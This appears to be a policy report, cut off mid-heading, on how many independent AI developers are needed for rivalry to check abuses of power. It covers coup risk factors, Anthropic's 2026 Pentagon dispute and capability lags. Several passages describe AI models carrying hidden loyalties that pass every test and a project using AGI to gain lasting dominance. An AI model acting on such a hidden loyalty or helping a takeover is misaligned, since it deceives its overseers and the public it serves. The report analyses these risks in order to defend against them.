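# How Many Independent AI Developers Would Make Rivalry a Real Check on Power

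## The claim that rival AI developers restrain one another

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Few companies do this, because training is expensive and requires vast numbers of specialised chips. Nearly all of them are in the United States or China. They sell access to their models but often keep the newest ones to themselves for some months, and some supply governments and armed forces. If AI systems come to do much of the work that engineers, officials and soldiers do now, whoever controls them will also have power over much else. Several writers have therefore asked how a company head or a head of state might use AI to take lasting control of a country.

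A common reassurance is that competition keeps AI developers in check. On this view, a company cannot do as it likes while others have AI of similar strength and would object, and neither can a government that depends on a company's models. How reassuring this is depends on how many rival developers there are and how independent they are of one another, two things people often confuse.

In this report, a check is an action that another actor can and would take to prevent, stop or reverse an abuse of power. A rival that could expose a plot but has no reason to is therefore not a check. The controller is the person, company or government whose abuse of AI the check should stop. Two developers are independent, for a given abuse, if what disables or captures one does not also disable or capture the other.

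### How obedient AI could concentrate power

Until now nobody has been able to take over a state alone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains why in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. A general who declares a coup has to convince the rest of the army that it has already succeeded, since few soldiers want to end up on the losing side. He then needs officials, businesses and workers to carry on as before. Davidson mentions Ghana, where discontent under a military government became so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic regime. A president who dismantles the courts and the legislature from within, as in Venezuela, also needs supporters and has to offer them a justification they can rally behind. AI good enough to do these people's jobs would reduce the need for their cooperation.

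Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the idea in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which names three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

A dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, any of whom may refuse an order. A loyal workforce of robots and software agents that put one person's instructions above everything else would not refuse. This could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario from the paper, a government buys combat robots during a confrontation with a foreign power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first when the two conflict. In the interview, Davidson added that current US law might well permit a military to program its robots to simply obey the commander-in-chief.

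A hidden loyalty is harder to see coming, because the model appears to serve the institution that bought it while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company who has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI. He would order those systems to build the disloyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until a model that had passed every test ended up in the army's equipment. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of the military's systems would be enough if they obeyed the plotter and the other nine-tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

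Even if the army uses no AI, a few people inside a company or a government might have sole use of systems that surpass human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. They could use these systems to break into military networks, build weapons in secret, or outmanoeuvre the opposition. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up its own development, a delay of months could amount to an enormous gap in capability.

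The factors could reinforce one another. An executive with a loyal workforce could have it plant hidden loyalties in AI models, and if he also had exclusive access to the best AI, outsiders would lack the skill to find them. This is a forecast. According to the paper, published in April 2025, each factor depended on AI much more advanced than what existed then, and planting a hidden loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at the time.

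### Competition as the remedy

Forethought grants that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". The case for competition builds on this point, and it is stronger than the general argument that monopolies are bad.

If several developers have models of roughly equal strength, each has staff and AI that can examine a competitor's model for a hidden loyalty, and a commercial reason to publish what they find. If there is a single leading developer, nobody outside it has that skill, and its own audits provide little assurance because the AI that carries them out may itself be disloyal. Several developers can also supply systems that monitor one another where betrayal would do the most harm, such as in weapons control, and an army that buys from all of them is not brought down by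 a flaw in one developer's systems. Companies that compete for customers also have to sell their good models fairly soon, which gives legislators, courts, journalists and other firms capable AI that they can use to resist abuses of power.

The best argument for rivalry, though, is that it is harder to undo than rules. Rules for a single national project could aim to provide the same protection, for example by requiring outside inspections and licensing many companies to sell its models. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), points out that those who run the project could abandon the rules once it has enough power. They could not remove a competitor's wish to survive in the same way. The note adds that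 the US president's attention is limited, so with fewer projects, each would be more closely tied to the government and fewer separate centres of power would remain.

The paper says it is very unclear whether merging the projects would be good or bad. Its best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that merging would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. But a single project might race less and might guard its models better against theft.

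Others who fear concentration want AI spread beyond a few strong companies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the essay "Balance of power" in December 2025. The Cryptonomist (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, describes his position on AI as a call for intelligence spread across many actors on open infrastructure, with models that people run locally instead of closed systems owned by large technology firms. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay, that today's handful of secretive laboratories is not a truly competitive market. He wants an open research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He cites a policy under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could silently degrade answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI. Anthropic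 reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that the company had thought the decision its own to make.

The claim has at least two versions. In the first, a few companies of equal strength restrain each other. In the second, the restraint comes from the many people who have good AI themselves, so five closed companies would provide almost as little restraint as one. People who point to the rivalry between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually have the first version in mind, and it is easier to examine because one can list the companies.

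Even in that version, competition reduces some of the three risk factors more than others. It works best against exclusive access, which by definition means that no one else has the same tools, and fairly well against hidden loyalties. It may do very little against a head of state who openly gives orders to obedient systems, because he has no secret for a rival to expose and can replace a supplier that refuses with one that complies. Forethought takes a similar position, that the risk is significantly higher with a sole project but that there is still a serious risk of executives or senior officials seizing power even where several companies have similar capabilities.

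### The developers of late 2026

Rivalry in late 2026 looked intense on the surface. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve models between 7 October and 18 November, and forty-four over the year to that date, according to the Hindi newspaper report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, and the Chinese company Alibaba launched one in the same period, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The table lists the main developers at the end of that month. "None" means the developer is not a subsidiary of another company.

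| Developer | Parent company | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | United States |
| OpenAI | None | United States |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | United States |
| Meta | None | United States |
| xAI | SpaceX | United States |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | None | China |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | None | China |
| Zhipu AI (GLM models) | None | China |
| DeepSeek | None (sister firm of the hedge fund High-Flyer) | China |

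The entry for xAI reflects its merger with Elon Musk's rocket company. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey of four American AI companies from August 2026, treats the merger as xAI's route into the public stock market.

The nine developers' models are not equally capable. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many tests of ability into one score. In late November, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 and the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an industry newsletter, went further and called the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI.

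### Several names, perhaps fewer checks

The more serious doubt is that even companies of equal ability may not be independent. In a hypothetical case where each of four rivals had a 50% chance of failing to act against an abuse, independently of the others, all four would fail one time in sixteen. But if a single owner could silence all four, they would all fail whenever that owner chose.

Such links are already common in the industry. Apple builds AI features under its own name, but *AI in 2026* (Harsh Shivam, 2026) reports that its future models will be based on Google's Gemini under a partnership Apple announced in January 2026. A buyer who took one system from each company would rely largely on the same model. The article also reports that Nvidia, a major supplier of the chips developers use for training, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Forethought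 describes a military version of the problem. A country that bought its autonomous weapons from several manufacturers would gain very little protection if all the manufacturers used the same AI project's systems to design the weapons, since that project could then subvert every one.

Government pressure can also make companies less independent of one another. In June 2026 Washington temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, which the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says shocked Europe. Earlier that year the Pentagon acted against Anthropic after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate other American technology firms. If that reading is right, the Pentagon's action affected every American company in the table.

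Rivals therefore have to be independent in five respects. They are independent in ownership if no one investor, founder or parent company can direct them both, in computing supply if no one chipmaker, cloud company or licensing office can cut them both off, and in jurisdiction if no one government can command them both. They are independent in personnel if they do not share directors, senior staff or convictions that would lead both to ignore the same abuse. They are independent in model lineage if neither one's model descends from the other's, or from a common ancestor that could pass the same hidden flaw to both.

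A pair of developers can pass some of these tests and fail others. OpenAI and Moonshot, for instance, answer to different governments, but many observers believe Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several of those laboratories deny it.

### An order for judging the claim

Whether rivalry checks power can only be judged for a particular abuse, which requires specifying who controls the AI, what they would do with it, and what a rival could do to stop them. A competitor that could discover that an army's software is secretly loyal to someone may still be unable to stop a president who openly gives the army orders.

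The next step is to count the developers whose models are close enough to the controller's to be useful against that abuse. Applying the five tests of independence will usually reduce this count, because two companies that the same event would disable provide little more of a check than one.

A developer must also be willing to act against a rival. It may have the skill to expose an abuse and be fully independent of the abuser, yet keep quiet because it profits from the arrangement, fears retaliation, or would rather share the power than fight over it.

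Only then does it make sense to decide how many willing and independent developers would have to exist for the check to hold even after some had failed. The last step is to weigh the added risks. Every additional developer is under pressure to hurry and is another place where a dangerous model could escape or fall into the wrong hands, so a number that seems ample protection against a coup may be too high for other reasons.

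## Name the abuse and what rivals would do about it

The number of AI developers needed to stop an abuse of power depends on who the controller is and what rivals would have to do about him. Five might be more than enough to stop a plot that relies on a hidden loyalty in the army's AI, because one rival that finds the loyalty and publishes the evidence could wreck the plot, even if the others do nothing. But five might be far too few to stop a president from getting software that tracks his opponents, because if four refuse, he will still get it from the fifth.

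The controller may be the head of an AI company, a head of government, or both working together. A company head already has a frontier model and mainly needs the rest of the industry not to interfere. A head of government normally has to get models from a company, so companies can refuse to supply them. When the two cooperate, the company head provides the models and the head of government keeps the rest of the industry from interfering.

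### Four tasks for a rival

A rival can refuse to sell the controller a model, exclude certain uses in the contract, or train the model to refuse certain requests.

A rival can also expose the abuse by giving evidence to people who can act on it, such as judges, legislators, army officers or journalists. It can keep others supplied with AI comparable to the controller's, so that a newspaper or court does not have to buy from him or go without. It can help others resist, for instance by repairing software that his systems would attack, or by lending engineers to a legislature that wants to inspect what the army has bought.

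A company cannot always refuse government work, notice abuses and report them. If it refuses a government contract, it can no longer see what the government does with AI. If it takes the contract, its staff might notice an abuse, but secrecy laws may forbid them to report it.

### Refusal needs everyone, exposure needs one

Refusal stops the controller only if every developer that could do the job refuses. If there are n such developers and each refuses independently with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ. Exposure needs only one developer to speak up. If each does so independently with probability q, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

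The table applies these formulas to invented probabilities of 80% that a given developer refuses and 30% that it exposes the abuse. The last column is for a task that requires two developers to act, when each has a 30% chance of doing so.

| Developers | All refuse | At least one exposes | At least two act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 33% | 83% | 47% |

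Adding developers therefore makes it less likely that all of them refuse and more likely that the abuse is exposed, even though each developer in the table is far more willing to refuse than to speak up. With seven developers, the chance of exposure is over 90%, while the chance that all seven refuse is 21%. For five developers to have a 90% chance of all refusing, each would have to be about 98% likely to refuse.

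Supplying others is usually like exposure, because one willing developer is enough if it has the computing power to serve everyone the controller has cut off. If it can serve only half of them, a second developer must join, and the last column applies. Helping others resist usually belongs in that column too, because defending a country's courts, banks and power stations against a controller's AI is probably more than one company can manage.

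The number n includes only developers whose models are good enough for the purpose. If two companies pull far ahead of the rest, a president who needs the best AI has two suppliers to ask instead of five, which makes a joint refusal more likely and exposure less likely.

One rival's accusation is enough only if people believe it. Rivals have commercial reasons to accuse each other, and if each of five developers independently had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 23%. After several false alarms, legislators may ignore a true accusation.

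Both formulas also assume that the developers are independent, and that none keeps quiet because it expects another to speak up.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 a frontier developer refused the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and its rivals had to decide whether to take its place. The department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, as Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic was the first of the four to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through the software company Palantir, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*.

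The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, summarised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures Major Deal with Pentagon as Trump, Hegseth Condemn Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable to run weapons without people. Anthropic offered to research ways to make such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon declined.

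Late in the talks, the Pentagon proposed terms that included some of Anthropic's wording. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the negotiations, Anthropic still expected the department to set the limits aside whenever it thought this necessary.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide how an elected government fights. It accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, a description the company rejected, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The objection is serious, because a company that could halt an army's software whenever it disapproved of an operation would itself hold a good deal of power. The dispute is evidence of what happens when a developer says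 no, but it does not show that the Pentagon was planning either of the uses Anthropic refused.

On 27 February the deadline for a deal passed. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used to keep products vulnerable to foreign sabotage out of military systems. No American company had received it before. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* points out. Several lawyers doubted that Hegseth had the authority to impose such a ban.

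Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to run models on the classified networks.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement contained the two limits Anthropic had wanted. Yet OpenAI had also accepted use for "any lawful purpose". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, suggests both could be true if the contract merely referred to existing US law on surveillance and Pentagon policy on weapons. The limits would then last only as long as the law and the policy did.

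Anthropic wanted human oversight of autonomous weapons, while Altman spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force". The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* notes that oversight requires someone to be involved before a weapon fires, while responsibility can be assigned afterwards.

OpenAI relied more on technical control than on contract language. Its models would run only in the cloud, never on drones or aircraft, it would decide which safeguards to build in, and its security-cleared staff would work alongside officials. It also announced a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. On 2 March the company updated its statement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), to say that the parties had added language against domestic surveillance, including surveillance with personal data bought from commercial sellers.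 Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

Outsiders have not been able to check much of this because the full contract is not public. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the intelligence agencies were really excluded. Anthropic helps fund the political group Carson co-founded, so he is not a neutral observer.

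In September the same news site published a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document but later withdrew the confirmation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier successfully resisted one demand. The episode also shows that the Pentagon cared about refusals built into the model as well as those written into contracts.

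### More suppliers, and two court rulings

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and Oracle became the eighth. The agreements allowed "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that relying on one company would have been irresponsible. He said that when the department learned its partner would not work in the way it wanted, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers" (Newsmax, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*, 2026). The Pentagon responded to a refusal by adding suppliers, which raises n in the formula.

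Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, deals with the risk that an adversary compromises a military system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco threw out Hegseth's order under that law, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk of manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order under that law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the majority's reasons. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation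 would breach its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required a malicious supplier.

Together, the rulings give a developer more protection for speaking out than for refusing a contract term. Lin held that the government could not punish Anthropic for its public statements. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority found that the order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and that the company's advocacy played no part. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

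If so, the ruling affects every later refusal. If fear of a similar order cut each developer's chance of refusing from 80% to 60% in the illustration above, the chance that all five refuse would fall from 33% to 8%.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were still "definitely supply chain risks" (Freedom Bunker 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

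### Did the refusal achieve anything?

The simplest reading is that the refusal failed because the Pentagon could use other suppliers. It had a replacement the same day, and it did not strictly need OpenAI's consent, because xAI already had a deal for classified work. Google's agreement reportedly allowed "any lawful government purpose", according to CNA's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* (2026). That report came in the same week that hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to reject classified work.

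Replacing Claude took much longer than signing a contract. In September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the migration was nearly complete, about seven months after the break. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models for operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so the refusal did not interrupt the military's work. A controller who can keep the old model running until the new one is ready loses very little. A seven-month gap would matter more if the supplier could withdraw its model at once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that in court the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. OpenAI may be better able to withdraw its models because it insists on running them in the cloud, where access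 is easier to cut off.

On the other reading, the refusal shaped the terms that Anthropic's rivals obtained. OpenAI's earlier dealings with the Pentagon offer some support for this. In early February, OpenAI was preparing to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", which would have prevented the company from imposing its own limits. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) describes months of deliberation over whether employees would accept this. By the end of February, Altman was promising the same limits as Anthropic, and about 70 OpenAI employees had signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic.

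Pentagon officials apparently worried about this effect. Axios reports that they thought Amodei had published his statement partly to sway engineers at rival companies, and that they would have minded less if he had withdrawn quietly. Some of the May agreements also contained promises about civil liberties, and one called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Michael described such guardrails as "negotiable" with every company.

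There is better evidence of a change in what rivals promised than of a change in what the Pentagon can do. OpenAI may have wanted those limits anyway, since Altman told his staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and the classified agreement covered more sensitive work than the portal did. Outsiders who haven't seen the contract can't tell whether the limits would bind an official determined to ignore them.

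Anthropic did achieve something closer to exposure. It made public what the Pentagon was asking for, which gave judges, journalists and other companies' employees something to react to, and one company was enough for that. But it revealed a disagreement over contract terms, not a hidden plot. Exposing a secret abuse would require access to classified government systems, and Anthropic gave up some of that access by refusing.

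Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, an estimate no court has confirmed, but the loss was survivable. The company still raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Most of its revenue came from other customers. A developer that depended on military contracts could hardly have taken the same risk.

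### The tasks for each controller

Anthropic refused a government that needed a supplier. Rivals would have different opportunities to respond to other controllers, as the table shows. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Controller | Refuse service | Expose the abuse | Keep others supplied | Help others resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | Almost no effect, because he has his own models | Strong, since one rival can test the models he sells, though not those he keeps in-house | Strong while one rival has comparable models and enough computing power | Strong, because the government, courts and army probably want the help |
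| Head of government | Works only if every capable supplier refuses, and he can punish those that do | Strong against a secret plan and weak against orders he gives openly; secrecy laws shield classified work | Doubtful, because he can press companies at home to drop his opponents | Probably takes several developers, and those at home risk reprisals |
| Both together | Almost no effect, because he already has a willing supplier | Valuable while the pact is secret, but rivals see little of the partner's models or the classified work | Depends largely on developers abroad and on models that people already run themselves | Hardest, because resisters face the state's powers and a frontier developer's AI at once |

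## Count the developers close enough to matter

In the formulas for refusal and exposure, n is the number of developers whose models are good enough for the task. Finding n requires deciding how far behind the leader a developer can be and still qualify. Size matters too, because an industry with one giant and three small competitors is very different from one with four equals.

### How far behind is too far

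A developer's lag is the time it needs to match what the leader can do now. A rival counts if its lag is shorter than the time the leader needs to turn its lead into lasting control.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the head of the leading company has a model that could take over his country's military networks in six months. A rival four months behind will have a comparable model two months before he finishes, and can use it to find his intrusions and help the army shut him out. A rival eight months behind will have one two months too late. Even the nearer rival may not act in time, because its staff first have to notice what is happening and persuade the generals to let them in. To stop him, a rival's lag plus the time it needs to respond must total less than six months.

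The time the leader needs depends on the abuse. An army of robots requires factories, which take years to build today. If a plot relies on a hidden loyalty, rivals have until the day the plotter uses it. Breaking into networks might take only weeks. The same company can therefore be close enough to check one abuse but too far behind to check another.

Some tasks don't require a rival to match the leader. An employee can leak a document without a model, and an older model may be good enough to do real damage or prevent it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings about models whose weights anyone can download, includes an October 2026 test of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model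 turned the fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The cut-off matters most where a rival has to beat the leader's AI directly, for example by repairing software faster than the leader's systems can attack it.

### The lags in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table below uses the scores Epoch AI published in June 2026. It gives each developer's best-scoring model, the month when any company's model first reached that score, and the time from then until 16 June.

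| Developer | Best model | Score | Score first reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | April 2026 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | December 2025 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | November 2025 | 7 months |
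| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | August 2025 or earlier | At least 10 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | August 2025 or earlier | At least 10 months |

The top two scores differ by much less than their margin of error, so OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied. If OpenAI's chief executive had been the controller that month, a three-month cut-off would have left one rival, Anthropic. A five-month cut-off would have added Google, an eight-month cut-off would have raised the count to six, and a one-year cut-off would probably have included all eight.

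A six-month cut-off would have excluded every Chinese developer. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

The order may have changed since June, because Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index by late November.

Frequent changes at the top are less reassuring than they may look, because the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but none of the 17 models that have led since then lasted even 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks. Yet on the June scores, OpenAI held first place from August 2025 to mid-June 2026 except for about three weeks in November and December, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Some of OpenAI's run rests on tiny differences. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic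 released models only 0.3 points apart, and a slightly different mix of tests could have given Anthropic the lead for a month.

Other tests rank the companies differently. xAI is at the bottom of the table on the ECI, but in March 2026 it was second, behind Anthropic, on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Four companies were within 25 points of each other there, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the standard formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, 79 points behind Anthropic, would still win about 39% of their contests. But people's preferences in a chat are probably a poor guide to which model would win a fight over a military network.

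It would be better to measure lag on the skill the abuse requires. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones overall since January 2026. In hacking, Epoch's October figure was six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the hacking lag at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch's overall figure was about three months in October 2025, so despite that headline, it is hard to say the gap is closing.

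The choice of index also affects the result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, the same model is about seven months behind. A five-month cut-off would therefore include Zhipu on the first index but not on the second.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If the leader keeps its best model in-house for three months before release and a rival releases at once, the rival's real lag is three months longer than the published one. Governments or auditors with access to unreleased models could correct for this, but the public can't.

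### The same lag when progress speeds up

A four-month lag puts a developer further behind if AI progress accelerates. If progress runs at five times its old pace, a four-month lag equals twenty months of progress at the old pace.

Epoch's four-month gap for open-weight models equaled about 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the index rose five times as fast, the same four months would equal 40 points, which is more than the difference between OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Pro, its best model of April 2026.

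The lag in months may not stay fixed either. Suppose the leader reaches the point where AI can do most AI research, and its progress jumps to five times the old pace. A rival four months behind reaches that point in month four, when the leader is already twenty months' worth of progress past it at the old pace. If the rival then also moves at five times the old pace, it stays four months behind. But if it has fewer chips and manages only two and a half times the old pace, it takes until month twelve to make the same twenty months' worth of progress. The leader had done so by month four, so the lag has doubled to eight months.

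It is uncertain whether progress will accelerate this much. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a chance of about 60% that a period of rapid progress in which AI improves AI software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. At three times the old pace, a developer four months behind would trail by as much progress as used to take a year.

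Faster AI would also shorten the time the leader needs to carry out a plot, at least for the parts that consist of thinking, writing code or persuading people. Building factories and moving troops would speed up less. A rival could therefore stop being close enough to matter even if its lag in months never changed.

### When a lead becomes permanent

In an extreme version of this argument, no rival would be close enough to matter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note the institute describes as work in progress, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence. If that AI quickly improved itself far beyond human ability, the project could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, "unless quickly checked by other actors". It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. It might also use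 sabotage, persuasion or force to keep others from building similar AI, in which case a rival only a few months behind might never catch up.

The argument depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought says nobody knows these things yet, and a very fast, sustained and concentrated takeoff can't be ruled out. It also thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up in this position, because the company's own government has far more force and can take the company over. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, and so get the model themselves. In both cases the check comes from states, so counting AI companies would miss it.

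A lead can also become permanent without any sudden leap in ability. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled two competing economies. In his model, better AI is used more widely, which gives the leader experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. He ran thousands of simulations with very different assumptions. In some, the follower caught up by copying the leader. In others, the feedback was so strong that even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, and reinvested income alone could produce this result.

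The two routes call for different responses. A blog post on the model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that one of the follower's policies, "full stack denial", prevented lasting dominance in over 90% of the cases driven by reinvestment, even when the leader's income was already five times as large. It worked in only 12% of the cases driven by an intelligence explosion. The model covers whole economies and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so these percentages don't carry over to companies. But they are a reason to set a strict cut-off if a software explosion seems likely. They also suggest that a rival with an excellent model but few customers or chips may not stay close for long, so its size matters too.

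### Counting by size

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each company's market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny companies scores close to zero.

For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. For five companies with 20% each, it is 5 × 400 = 2,000.

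The effective number of companies is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which is the number of equal companies that would give the same HHI. If n companies are the same size, each has a share of 100/n percent, so the HHI is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. The effective number is 5 for the five equal companies and 3.3 for the four unequal ones.

Squaring market shares gives large companies most of the weight. A market with one company at 50% and ten at 5% has eleven companies, but its HHI is 2,750 and its effective number is 3.6. This correction is useful when people cite the many small AI developers as evidence of healthy competition. However, the effective number corrects only for size and doesn't account for shareholdings or links that would make several companies fail together.

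The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission use the HHI to decide which mergers to examine. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, the level for about 5.6 equal companies. A market of five equal AI developers would therefore be highly concentrated. If a merger leaves the market above that line and raises the HHI by more than 100, the agencies presume the merger is illegal. In the four-company example, a merger of the two smallest would raise the HHI by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

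The 1,800 line is a policy choice, and crossing it doesn't mark any particular change in how well rivals check power. The 2010 version of the guidelines set the line at 2,500, the level of a market split equally among four companies. In February 2025 the commission's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 version would stay in force under the Trump administration. The agencies can change it again without new legislation, so anyone making a legal argument should check that it still applies.

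### Shares of what?

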